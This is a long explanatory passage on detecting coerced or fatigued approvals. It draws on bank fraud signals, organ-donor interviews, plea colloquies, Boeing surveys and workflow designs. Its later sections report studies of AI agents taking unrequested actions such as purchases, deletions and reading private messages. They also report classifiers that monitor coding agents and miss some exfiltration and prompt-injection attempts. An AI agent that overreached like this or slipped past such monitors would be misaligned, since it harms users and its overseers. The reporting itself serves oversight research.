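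A bank can look for several signs while a customer is making a payment, and an employer could look for the same ones when someone approves a payment at work:

| Sign | How a scam could cause it | Innocent explanation | What a threat at work might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call during the transfer | The criminal gives instructions | The customer is checking the details with a builder | No call, because the threat came last week |
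| Screen sharing | The criminal watches or controls the computer | The IT department is fixing something | A manager stands behind the approver |
| New payee | The money goes to the criminal's account | Any first payment | Possibly an established supplier who is part of the fraud |
| Unusual hesitation | The customer has doubts or waits for instructions | The customer is reading carefully | The approver looks for a way out |

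Hesitation is the least reliable of the four. An approval is supposed to make someone stop and think, so a system that treats pauses as suspicious would flag the most careful approvers. Fast decisions can be a sign of fatigue, so an employer who watched for both fatigue and coercion could end up questioning approvers whether they were quick or slow.

Screen sharing may be becoming less useful as a sign of coercion. The foreword to UK Finance's report, written by two companies that sell fraud detection, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, says that remote-access fraud has declined as criminals put more effort into manipulating people. It also praises software that detects small changes in customers' behaviour, but gives no error rate.

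Banks cannot see some signs directly. For example, a banking app may not detect that its user is on the phone. In a project called Scams Signal, mobile networks send banks information in real time. Combining signs like these is useful, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, that 60% of scam payments and 2% of ordinary ones happen during a call, and that 95% of scam payments and 10% of ordinary ones go to a new payee. A call alone raises the chance of a scam to about 1 in 330. If the two signs are independent, a call and a new payee together raise it to about 1 in 36.

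Being on a call and paying a new payee probably aren't independent signs, because people often ring someone for their bank details before paying them for the first time. If 10% of ordinary payments to new payees happen during a call, the chance that an alarm based on both signs is right is only about 1 in 176. A bank that treated the signs as independent would think its alarms were almost five times as reliable as they are. The same mistake is easy to make with approvals, where an urgent deadline, a senior requester and an evening request tend to occur together for legitimate reasons.

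### When staff call the police

The Banking Protocol, a British scheme, trains staff in bank branches and post offices to recognise from the circumstances that a criminal may have targeted a customer, and to call the police. UK Finance reports 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025, and says the scheme stopped criminals from taking £58.8 million. That is about £4,900 per call, and roughly a tenth of what customers lost that year to the frauds that succeeded.

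There was about one arrest for every 88 calls, but the calls without an arrest weren't necessarily false alarms, because the criminal is often nowhere near the branch. The totals don't show how many calls were mistaken or how many victims staff missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or false alarm rate from them. The £58.8 million is also partly a guess about what would have happened. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid the criminal later by another route.

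One case from April 2025 comes close to coercion. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and came to a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested the two men in it on suspicion of fraud. The customers, whom UK Finance describes as vulnerable, said the company had cold-called them and was very pushy. UK Finance mentions no threat, but the men's presence outside may have been enough to intimidate the customers.

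A computer would have found it harder to spot the problem, because the customers had paid this company before and people do pay roofers large sums. The customers' own description of the situation, along with the van, probably revealed it.

UK police forces can also warn banks in advance that a customer may be especially vulnerable to fraud. Banks and other payment firms received 741 such notices in 2025, very few compared with 248,070 cases. An employer could similarly check payments more closely when the person approving them has reported a threat before. It would have to do so discreetly, because others won't report threats if approvers who do so then lose their responsibilities.

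### From tricked customers to threatened approvers

Nearly all of this experience concerns deception. UK Finance defines these cases as ones in which a criminal tricks the customer, so a detector trained on them is trained to recognise people who believe a false story. An approver who is being threatened may behave quite differently.

Warnings are the clearest example of a defence against deception that doesn't carry over to coercion. They help when someone lacks a fact, such as that an account doesn't belong to their solicitor. UK Finance says warnings and checks on the payee's name may catch scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, but victims of investment scams are likely to pay regardless because they trust the payee. A threatened finance officer already knows the payment is wrong, so an "Are you sure?" prompt only makes her confirm it again.

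Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. A coercer could also start with small demands, so that the approver's record makes a later, larger demand look routine. A check that compares each approval only with the same person's recent behaviour would miss this.

Delay carries over best because it doesn't require the approver to do or admit anything. Since October 2024, British law has allowed payment firms to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. That can be enough time for a deceived customer to talk to a relative, or for a colleague to ask why a director was so insistent. A stress reading that is right once in 1,050 times would hardly count as reasonable grounds, but a combination of circumstances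 might.

The delay, like the response to a duress signal, must not single out the coerced approver. A hold on every large payment to a recently changed account would meet that condition, but one triggered by her sweating hands would not.

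## Asking approvers in private

Sensors and payment data can at best suggest that someone forced an approver. The approver usually knows, so an organisation could ask, provided that whoever made the threat can't hear the answer or punish the approver for it. Transplant regulators, criminal courts and doctors who assist dying patients all have to check that a person's consent is free before it takes effect, and they do this largely by asking questions.

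### How Britain questions organ donors

Someone who gives a relative a kidney may be under great pressure from the family. In the UK, removing an organ from a living person for transplant is a crime unless a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, has approved the donation. The Authority must be satisfied that the donor consents freely and gets no reward. The Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015), updated in 2024, describes the process:

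1. **Referral.** The donor's doctor refers the case to an independent assessor, a trained interviewer with no connection to the donor, the recipient or the transplant team. Assessors don't see medical notes, and they don't share their findings with the transplant team.
2. **Documents.** The assessor checks both people's identity and asks for proof of their relationship, such as birth certificates or photographs taken over many years.
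3. **Separate interviews.** The law requires the assessor to interview the donor and the recipient separately. The donor must have some time alone with the assessor, who can ask them to pan the camera around the room if they meet by video. Any interpreter must be a professional with no personal connection to the case.
4. **Questions.** The donor describes the operation and its risks without being fed the answers, and must understand that they can withdraw at any time before it. The assessor then asks about pressure and reward. The recipient has to say whether they or anyone else has pressed the donor.
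5. **Joint interview.** The assessor also sees the two together, watches how they behave and asks about pressure and reward again. The Authority requires this as a matter of policy, except when the donor is giving to an unknown stranger.
6. **Decision.** The assessor reports to the Authority, which decides on the balance of probabilities. Kidney exchanges and gifts to unknown strangers go to three of its board members.

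The test in the guidance is whether someone else has "overborne" the donor's will, which is broader than coerced sign-off because it doesn't require a threat. Consent is invalid if the donor is giving an organ only because of pressure from someone else, and may be invalid if the pressure is one reason among several.

The assessor's report has to record who first suggested the donation and what each person said about pressure, so that officials who weren't in the room can judge for themselves. The guidance's example of an inadequate report says, in almost exactly these words, that there was no evidence of coercion and that the donor seemed to be acting voluntarily. An approval log that contains only "approved" has the same fault, because it leaves out what a reviewer would need to judge whether the approval was voluntary.

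### Five years without a refusal

The Human Tissue Authority refused no applications between January 2017 and December 2021, according to its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2022). It approves roughly a thousand donations in an ordinary year. Its *2023/24 review* gives a low of 561 in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and its *2024/25 review* (2025) reports 1,115. The five years without a refusal therefore probably covered more than 3,000 applications.

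The interviews may still have caught some pressured donors. A donor who admits to being pressured can withdraw, and the assessor helps them tell the transplant team. The doctor then withdraws the referral, so the Authority has nothing to refuse. Transplant teams may also turn away doubtful pairs before the interview. The number of donors who withdraw after speaking to an assessor would be more informative than the number of refusals, although some will simply have changed their minds.

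To calculate a catch rate, the Authority would also need to know how many coerced donors it approved. *Living Organ Donation (LOD) update* (Porter and Chohan, 2023) describes an internal review of selected cases from the previous five years, which found no systemic weakness. The reviewers checked whether staff had followed the process, for example by sending the right cases to board members, but assessors can follow every step and still believe a lie.

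### A donor who had rehearsed

In 2021 Obinna Obeta received a kidney at the Royal Free Hospital in London from a man he falsely called his cousin. He had coached the donor to lie and obtained a fabricated affidavit about their relationship. The hospital's doctors and the independent assessors were "taken in by the lie", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R v Obeta and others sentencing remarks* (2023). The check on relationships failed, but the check on coercion may not have, because the judge made no finding on whether Obeta had exploited his donor.

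Obeta then helped a Nigerian senator, Ike Ekweremadu, arrange a kidney for his daughter using the same false story. The evidence suggested that an interpreter on the hospital's staff had agreed to help with "coaching the boy", as the judge put it in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R v Ekweremadu and ors* (2023). The case ended in trafficking convictions. The Human Tissue Authority's *UK conviction for human trafficking organ removal offence* (2023) points out that the case never reached the Authority, so it doesn't show how well assessors detect coercion.

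Separate interviews can expose two people who haven't agreed on their story, but if they have rehearsed it, their matching answers make the lie more convincing. The Authority has since stopped accepting affidavits as proof of a relationship and given assessors more training in the signs of trafficking. These signs include a donor who seems coached or lets someone else answer for them. The Authority also requires interpreters to be independent, but hospitals may still use professional interpreters from their own staff, so a corrupt interpreter could formally meet the requirement.

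Fear is harder to counter than coaching. Under the guidance, assessors should reassure donors that it is safe to speak, but they can't protect a donor who has to go home with the person threatening them. The joint interview adds another risk, because the assessor has to ask about pressure again in front of the recipient without revealing any fear the donor has just admitted.

The Authority could partly measure its accuracy by having assessors interview actors, some playing coerced donors and others willing ones. This would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate. It would also show whether the signs of coaching distinguish coerced donors from shy ones. But an actor has nothing to fear from telling the truth, so the catch rate would probably be higher than with real donors.

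### A judge's questions in open court

About 95% of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas (Redlich, Bibas and colleagues, 2017, *The Psychology of Defendant Plea Decision Making*). Before accepting one, a judge asks the defendant a series of questions, known as a plea colloquy, to establish that the plea is voluntary and that the defendant understands it. Unlike an organ donor, the defendant answers in public, usually with the prosecutor listening. In federal courts, the judge must rule out force, threats and any promises other than those in the plea agreement. A defendant who pleads guilty only to avoid a much longer sentence after a trial can therefore truthfully give the answers the judge needs to accept the plea.

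Many of the questions need only a yes or a no. In *The Ultimate Legal Fiction*, Redlich, Quas and Bettens argue that such questions are a poor test of whether a plea is valid. Most of the defendants they studied, who had just pleaded guilty, could not fully define words such as "plea", "right" and "appeal". This finding is about understanding and bears on coercion only indirectly. If defendants say they understand words they can't define, a "yes" when asked whether they are pleading freely may also mean only that they know which answer the court expects.

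*Plea validity in circuit court* suggests that the questioning also gets shorter when less seems to be at stake. In the 593 hearings observed, the 73 defendants who had bargained their charges down to misdemeanours (minor offences) had shorter hearings with fewer questions than the 520 who pleaded guilty to felonies. Judges can also stick too closely to general questions. Criminal Legal News reports a case in which a defendant mentioned problems with his medication and his state of mind, and an appeal court held that the judge should have asked follow-up questions. That case concerned mental capacity, but a frightened person might also only hint that something is wrong.

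Some people who pleaded guilty were later exonerated, and in every such case a judge had accepted the plea. These cases show that judges' questioning lets some false pleas through, but they don't show how often it catches coercion. An innocent person may choose to plead guilty because a trial is too risky, and nobody knows how many false pleas are never discovered.

### Assisted dying

California's End of Life Option Act requires the attending doctor to ask the patient in private whether they feel coerced or unduly influenced. Nobody else may be present except an interpreter, if one is needed, and the interpreter can't be a relative or an heir. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act relies partly on two witnesses, who must attest that the patient is acting voluntarily. At least one of them must be neither a relative nor someone who stands to inherit.

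The private conversation gives a threatened patient a chance to disclose the threat, which a witnessed signature doesn't. Neither is likely to reveal that a family has gradually convinced a patient they are a burden, because the patient may sincerely say the decision is their own.

These checks are harder to test against known cases than the checks for donors or defendants. When a doctor wrongly accepts a coerced request and the patient takes the lethal drug, the main witness is dead. The relatives could describe what happened, but one of them may be the coercer. A researcher could count the patients who told a doctor about pressure, but that would leave out everyone who kept quiet.

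### Questioning someone at work

An employer could adapt the donor interview for a few high-risk approvals, if the action can wait. The interviewer should come from outside the approver's chain of command, since a manager may be the one making the threats. Open questions are better than "Did anyone force you?", which invites a quick "no". The interviewer can ask the approver what the payment is for, who asked for it and what would have happened if they had refused, then speak to the requester separately and compare the answers.

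Like a payment delay, an interview must not single out the approver who raised the alarm. Every living organ donor is interviewed, but a company that can't interview every approver could also hold interviews about some randomly chosen approvals. If it interviews 5 people because of a warning and 45 at random, a coercer who sees that someone was interviewed and guesses that there was a warning has only a 10% chance of being right.

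### Boeing's engineers

Surveys avoid that problem because they can measure how common pressure is without identifying anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to do every safety review itself, so it authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve some work on its behalf. About 1,400 people at Boeing had this role in 2021. Boeing paid them, and their job included telling Boeing when a design wasn't acceptable.

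Between May and July 2021, 35% of the Boeing staff the FAA surveyed raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The FAA interviewed only 32 people (Stars and Stripes, 2021), so 35% is about 11 of them. Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share among the full group of 1,400 could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%.

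Not all of those 11 necessarily described undue pressure. According to WTTW News' *US Examining Boeing's Treatment of Safety-Related Employees* (2021), one engineer told the FAA of having to explain to a manager "why I can't approve something", and indicated that the company then looked for another engineer to approve it. Another said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it", according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. By the definition used here, that engineer's approvals weren't coerced. Some of the pressure came from colleagues who wanted to stay on schedule, which may not involve a threat.

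Boeing's own surveys covered many more people. In 2019, 44% of those who answered reported undue pressure from management and 37% were worried about retaliation if they spoke up, according to The Spokesman-Review. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that about 60% responded. That is a good response rate for this kind of survey, but the true share who felt pressure could still be anywhere from 26%, if none of the people who didn't respond had felt it, to 66%, if all of them had.

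In a later survey in 2022, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% said it had got worse. Boeing presented this as an improvement, and it may well have been one, but the question was about change, so the answers don't show how many engineers were still under pressure. Engineers who had never felt any and engineers who felt as much as before would presumably both have answered "no change".

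Boeing also appears to have analysed the answers by location and type of job. This can show which office has a problem, but it weakens anonymity. If only two approvers at a site do a particular job and one of them reports pressure, their manager will probably guess who it was.

### Letting a die answer

Randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even if someone sees their individual answers. Suppose a company asks 600 approvers, "In the past year, have you approved anything because you feared what would happen if you refused?" Each approver rolls a die in private. They say "yes" on a 1, say "no" on a 6, and answer truthfully on any other number. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the person rolled a 1.

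The company doesn't know who rolled what, but it knows the probabilities:

P(yes) = 1/6 + (2/3) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of approvers whose true answer is "yes". If 120 of the 600 say "yes", about 100 of them probably said it because they rolled a 1. The other 20 come from the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated prevalence is 20/400, or 5%.

The number of people who roll a 1 varies by chance, which makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is that of the "yes" share divided by 2/3:

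√(0.2 × 0.8 / 600) / (2/3) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 0% to 10%, so the company can't tell whether it has almost no coerced approvers or about 60. Asking directly would have given an interval of about 3% to 7% if everyone had told the truth.

Forcing more answers gives better privacy and a worse estimate. The figures below assume a true prevalence of 5% and that everyone follows the instructions:

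| Rule | Margin of error with 600 people | People needed to match a direct survey of 600 | Chance that someone who says "yes" has given in to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±1.7 points | 600 | 100% |
| One face forces "yes", one forces "no" | ±4.8 points | About 4,500 | 21% |
| Two faces force "yes", two force "no" | ±11.4 points | About 26,000 | 10% |

The protection isn't complete. If one face of the die forces a "yes" and another forces a "no", a "yes" raises from 5% to 21% the chance that a particular approver has given in to fear. A manager who saw the answers might become suspicious, so the company should still collect them anonymously.

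The die reduces precision less when pressure is common. If 35% of approvers were pressured, the margin of error with 600 people would be ±5.9 points with the die and ±3.8 without it. The method is of little use for a small team, because with 20 approvers and a prevalence of 5%, the margin is about ±26 points.

The die is worth using only if it makes people more honest. Suppose half of the 5% would deny it when asked directly. A direct survey would then give a precise but wrong answer of about 2.5%. With 600 people, that error is about as large as the typical error the die introduces, so neither method is clearly better. In a larger survey, the die's error shrinks while the error from lying remains.

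Frightened people may also refuse to say "yes" when the die tells them to, because it feels like a confession. If 10% of approvers say "no" whatever they roll, the share of "yes" answers falls from 20% to 18% and the estimate drops from 5% to 2%. If one in six does this, the estimate drops to zero. Giving half the staff a different rule makes it possible to estimate how many ignore the die, but widens the interval further.

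### Reporting pressure safely

A survey can justify an investigation, but it doesn't help an approver who is being threatened now. That person needs a way to report the threat without losing their job, and the report should bypass any managers who might be involved. The FAA, for example, wanted Boeing's approvers to be able to report undue pressure directly as well as answer annual surveys. The agency can also punish the company. According to a letter from Senator Cantwell's office (2020), it proposed penalties totalling $1.25 million that year, partly for alleged undue pressure on Boeing's approvers in South Carolina.

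Such measures didn't end the complaints. In a later letter, the Senate Commerce Committee cited a government inspector general, an expert panel and whistleblowers who had continued to report undue pressure. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), claims that two approvers who had resisted heavy pressure from Boeing then received performance reviews that damaged their careers. This is one side's account of a dispute. Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove because a bad review can have many explanations and the employer holds most of the records. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the employer, who must show another reason for any harm someone suffers at work after making a report the directive covers.

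Promises of confidentiality don't help much when only one person could have made the report. If a finance officer is the only one who knew that a payment was forced, the director who forced it will know who reported him. He can be less sure if other people could also have reported it. Since April 2024, clinicians in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who work closely with transplant patients have had to tell the Human Tissue Authority if they reasonably suspect a transplant crime. A similar duty for colleagues who see someone being pressured into an approval would mean the victim wasn't the only possible source.

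### Taking back an approval

An approver who couldn't safely refuse in the morning may be able to by the evening, once the coercer has left. A right to withdraw lets them take back the approval then, but only if the action hasn't yet taken effect. Organ donors can withdraw at any point before the surgeon removes the organ. If the transplant hasn't happened within 12 months of the Authority's decision, an assessor phones to check that the donor still wants to go ahead, so the donor doesn't need the courage to start the conversation.

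Defendants have a much weaker right to withdraw a guilty plea. In US federal courts, they need a fair and just reason once the judge has accepted the plea, and after sentencing they generally have to challenge the conviction on appeal or in separate proceedings. A coerced approver would struggle under a similar rule, because giving the reason means accusing the coercer. A workflow could instead let approvers withdraw without explanation and tell the requester only that the approval is no longer valid.

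The coercer may still guess what happened and repeat the threat. This would be less likely if every approver of a high-risk action were asked to confirm it privately before it took effect, because an approval could then also lapse when someone was ill or forgot.

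## Workflow designs that expose failure or limit its harm

Several design choices determine how much damage a failed review does, including how long people have to withdraw an approval. A design can reveal fatigue or coercion, or reduce the harm when nobody notices either.

### Fewer requests, ranked by risk

Sending approvers only the riskiest requests can reduce approval fatigue. In the load model, the benefit depends on how well the guard identifies those requests, and software still makes many mistakes in doing so.

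*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, describes a program that predicts what data people think an AI assistant should share. It was tested on the answers 205 people gave about invented scenarios, and was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when limited to its most confident predictions. Participants often gave the assistant more or less access than they should have, and even a program that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

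Another approach is to sort actions by their consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model read the description of each tool an agent could use and decide what the tool could do, such as delete something or spend money. A user's rule, such as "never delete", would then apply to every tool that could delete something. In a simulation of such rules, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use.

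Sending fewer requests doesn't reveal fatigue or coercion, and it can make fatigue harder to spot because each approver makes fewer decisions for an analyst to study.

### When users write the rules

Yan also tested whether people control an agent better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants were adults in the US who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which included handling emails and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned task required 11 of the actions. Yan calls the other 7 overreach because they went beyond the task, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

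One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model reviewed the actions first, let 8 go ahead and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Before starting, the last group wrote a rule for each of four categories, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

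| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. In the adjusted analysis, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

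Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt and 15 ran automatically, so badly chosen "allow" rules were not the main problem.

Yan can't say why these users approved so much. People who disliked an action may have chosen "never", so only the more willing ones saw a prompt, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if we count the 31 overreach actions that "never" rules blocked as refusals, the group approved 133 of 230, or 58%, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

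An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it may look like a cautious compromise. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". In this experiment, "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category and nothing the task required, though participants couldn't have known that in advance. Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule will produce. The software could also offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person after the user has approved several.

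The experiment also tested risk ranking on people. Automated review raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70% and gave participants about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8, but they approved slightly more of the overreach than without the review. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so ranking might help more in a long working day.

Some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. In each group, at least 84% of the people who saw a prompt to call the airport approved it. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended. The differences were slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

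The study took about 11 minutes, and nothing real was at stake. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so an organisation can't rely on asking users how much control they feel.

### Automated first review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides most cases without asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this is now the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The process has four steps:

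1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review, as do actions that a narrow user rule allows.
2. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way.
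4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic also reported that the system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of real dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

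Outside companies have also tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without auto mode, so this result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect. Yan notes that AmPermBench, which used deliberately ambiguous prompts, found that automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

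Among the flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Yan's results fit awkwardly with this, because people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with automated review blocked 53.9%. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it certainly doesn't show an advantage for automated review. The two studies differ in several ways:

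| | Anthropic's tester study | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 113 people from outside the software industry |
| What they judged | Commands from a coding agent | Everyday actions described in plain language |
| Actions to refuse | One clearly dangerous command per session | 7 of 18 actions, some of them only unrequested |
| Refused by people who saw every request | 13.6% | 59.6% |
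| Flagged by the program | 89% | 100% |
| Who decided after a flag | The program | The user |

Yan's participants probably did better than the testers because they understood what they were approving and often saw suspicious actions. Those asked to approve every action refused only about 6% of the required ones. By the formulas given earlier, their sensitivity was about 1.8 and their criterion about 0.7, so they could tell suspicious actions from required ones fairly well.

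The two studies appear to conflict over automated review mostly because of the difference in the last row of the table. Yan's program flagged all the overreach, and the participants then approved 46% of it. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions. Both studies show that a program can be good at spotting suspicious actions, and Yan's also shows how much of that benefit can be lost when a person makes the final decision. Some decisions should still be left to the user, because only they know, for example, whether they want travel insurance for $12.

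In the tester study, adding a person after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they would have to review them much more carefully than its testers reviewed commands.

Because a classifier doesn't get tired, comparing its decisions with a person's can reveal the person's fatigue. Someone who can't threaten the classifier can still threaten the user who is able to switch it off. Anthropic designed the classifier in auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and doing either without explanation could give an investigator reason to ask why.

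### Recording a judgement first

People tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvers record their own decision before seeing one. For example, a finance officer would look at the invoice and the account details, enter "release" or "reject" with a reason, and only then see the software's risk score or a colleague's opinion.

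Evidence on such measures is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which making people commit to an answer, or holding back information, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three similar measures failed, especially among participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

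The method records both decisions, so a reviewer can compare them. Suppose an officer initially disagrees with the software on 40 payments and changes her mind on 39. She may be deferring to it, or it may have information she lacks, so someone should check a few of those cases. If her first answers are all "release", each entered within two seconds, fatigue is more likely.

Having approvers record their own decision before they see a recommendation is harder to apply to permission prompts, because the agent's request is already a recommendation. The user would have to decide what the agent should do next before seeing its proposal, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The method is also weak against coercion, because someone who can dictate the final answer can usually dictate the first one too. It would help if the approver had recorded "reject" before the threat arrived,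 because the record would show the sudden change.

### Number matching

Many login systems ask the user to confirm a login on their phone. If this takes only a tap on "Approve", a tired user may confirm a login that someone else started. With number matching, the login screen shows a short number that the user has to enter on the phone. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so approving by reflex no longer works. A random guess at a two-digit number has a 1% chance of being right, and a user who guesses on ten separate prompts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one right.

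Number matching links an approval to a particular login screen, but it doesn't show that the user thought about whether the login should happen. It also fails if the user is coerced, or if the person who started the login gives them the number and persuades them to enter it. Failed or abandoned attempts may be worth investigating, because they can mean that someone else has the user's password.

Copying a number from a payment screen would protect less than matching one at login, because the finance officer can see every request that reaches her, including the fraudulent ones, and would soon copy the digits by habit. A better version would make her enter the last digits of the supplier's account from a record that the requester can't edit. If someone had changed the account on the invoice, the numbers wouldn't match.

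### Two approvers

Under dual authorization, either approver can stop an action. If each catches a share q of harmful requests and their misses are independent, the pair catches

1 − (1 − q)²

With the 13.6% from Anthropic's tester study, each person misses 86.4%. Both miss 0.864 × 0.864 = 74.6%, so the pair catches 25.4%. If they always miss the same requests, the pair still catches only 13.6%. In between, the pair's catch rate depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses:

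1 − (1 − q)² − ρ × q(1 − q)

| Correlation between misses | Pair's catch rate if each catches 13.6% | Pair's catch rate if each catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25.4% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 72% |
| 1 (identical) | 13.6% | 60% |

Two careless approvers are therefore a poor substitute for one careful one, even under the best assumption.

Two approvers miss the same problem when the same thing misleads them both. The screen may leave out the decisive fact, or both may trust the same requester, have had the same training or be tired after the same long week. The second approver may also look less closely after seeing that the first has approved. Pressure from a shared manager can also affect both.

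Two approvers tend to miss the same harmful requests, even if they never communicate, because some requests are harder to spot than others. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are fairly obvious, so each approver catches 60% of those, and the other 80% are subtle, so each catches only 2%. Each approver catches 13.6% overall, as before. But the pair catches 84% of the obvious requests and about 4% of the subtle ones, or 20% altogether. A second approver with different information, such as someone who phones the supplier, would catch more of the subtle ones.

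Dual authorization can also weaken each person's review, because it doubles the number of reviews and lets each approver rely on the other. If each person's catch rate falls from 13.6% to about 7%, two approvers catch no more than one did alone, even if they judge independently. Dual authorization blocks more harmless requests too. If each approver independently refuses 3% of them, the pair stops almost 6%.

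When two independent approvers disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, or they had different information. A third person should review the request before it goes ahead. To reveal these disagreements, the workflow should hide each answer until both people have decided, and collect the second answer even if the first is a refusal.

If two people separately review every request, the overlap between their refusals can, over time, be used to estimate how many harmful requests both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose investigators confirm that, over a year, one approver refused 12 harmful requests and the other refused 10, including 6 that both refused. The first approver caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the first approver's 12 refusals are 60% of all harmful requests, the estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20.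 Together the two approvers caught 16, so about four probably got past both.

Like the calculation for the pair, this method assumes that the two approvers' misses are independent. If both overlook the same subtle requests, it will overestimate their catch rates and underestimate how many requests they missed. It also needs many harmful requests when approvers are weak. If two people each catch 13.6% of harmful requests, they would both catch the same one less than 2% of the time, so it would take about 540 harmful requests to get ten that both caught.

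A coercer who controls only one of two approvers succeeds only if the other misses the problem. If the other approver catches 13.6% of harmful requests, the coercer will usually succeed. A refusal draws attention to the forced approval, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether that approval was coerced or an honest mistake.

### An approver chosen at random

If the workflow picks an approver at random when a request arrives, a coercer doesn't know in advance whom to threaten. With 20 possible approvers, someone who controls one of them has a 5% chance of getting that person. If the workflow picks two approvers, someone who controls two of the 20 has a 1 in 190 chance of getting both.

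If the system picks at random from 20 approvers and a coercer controls one of them, the coercer mustn't be able to cancel the request and try again for a new pick. Over 20 separate attempts, the chance of drawing the controlled approver at least once is 64%. A resubmitted request should go back to the same approver, and repeated cancellations should trigger a check. The system should also keep the approver's name secret until the decision takes effect. Secrecy doesn't stop a manager with power over all 20 approvers, so some approvers should work in another department.

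Random assignment also makes fatigue easier to spot, because everyone gets a similar mix of requests. Suppose two approvers each handle 500 requests from the same queue, and one refuses 15 while the other refuses 3. If they were equally strict, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The second approver may be tired or the first too strict, and planted requests could help tell which.

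However, a randomly chosen approver may know too little about the request. Someone who has never dealt with a supplier won't notice that its invoice looks odd. The system should therefore draw only from people qualified to judge the request. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend excluding anyone who would benefit from the approval.

### Delayed and reversible actions

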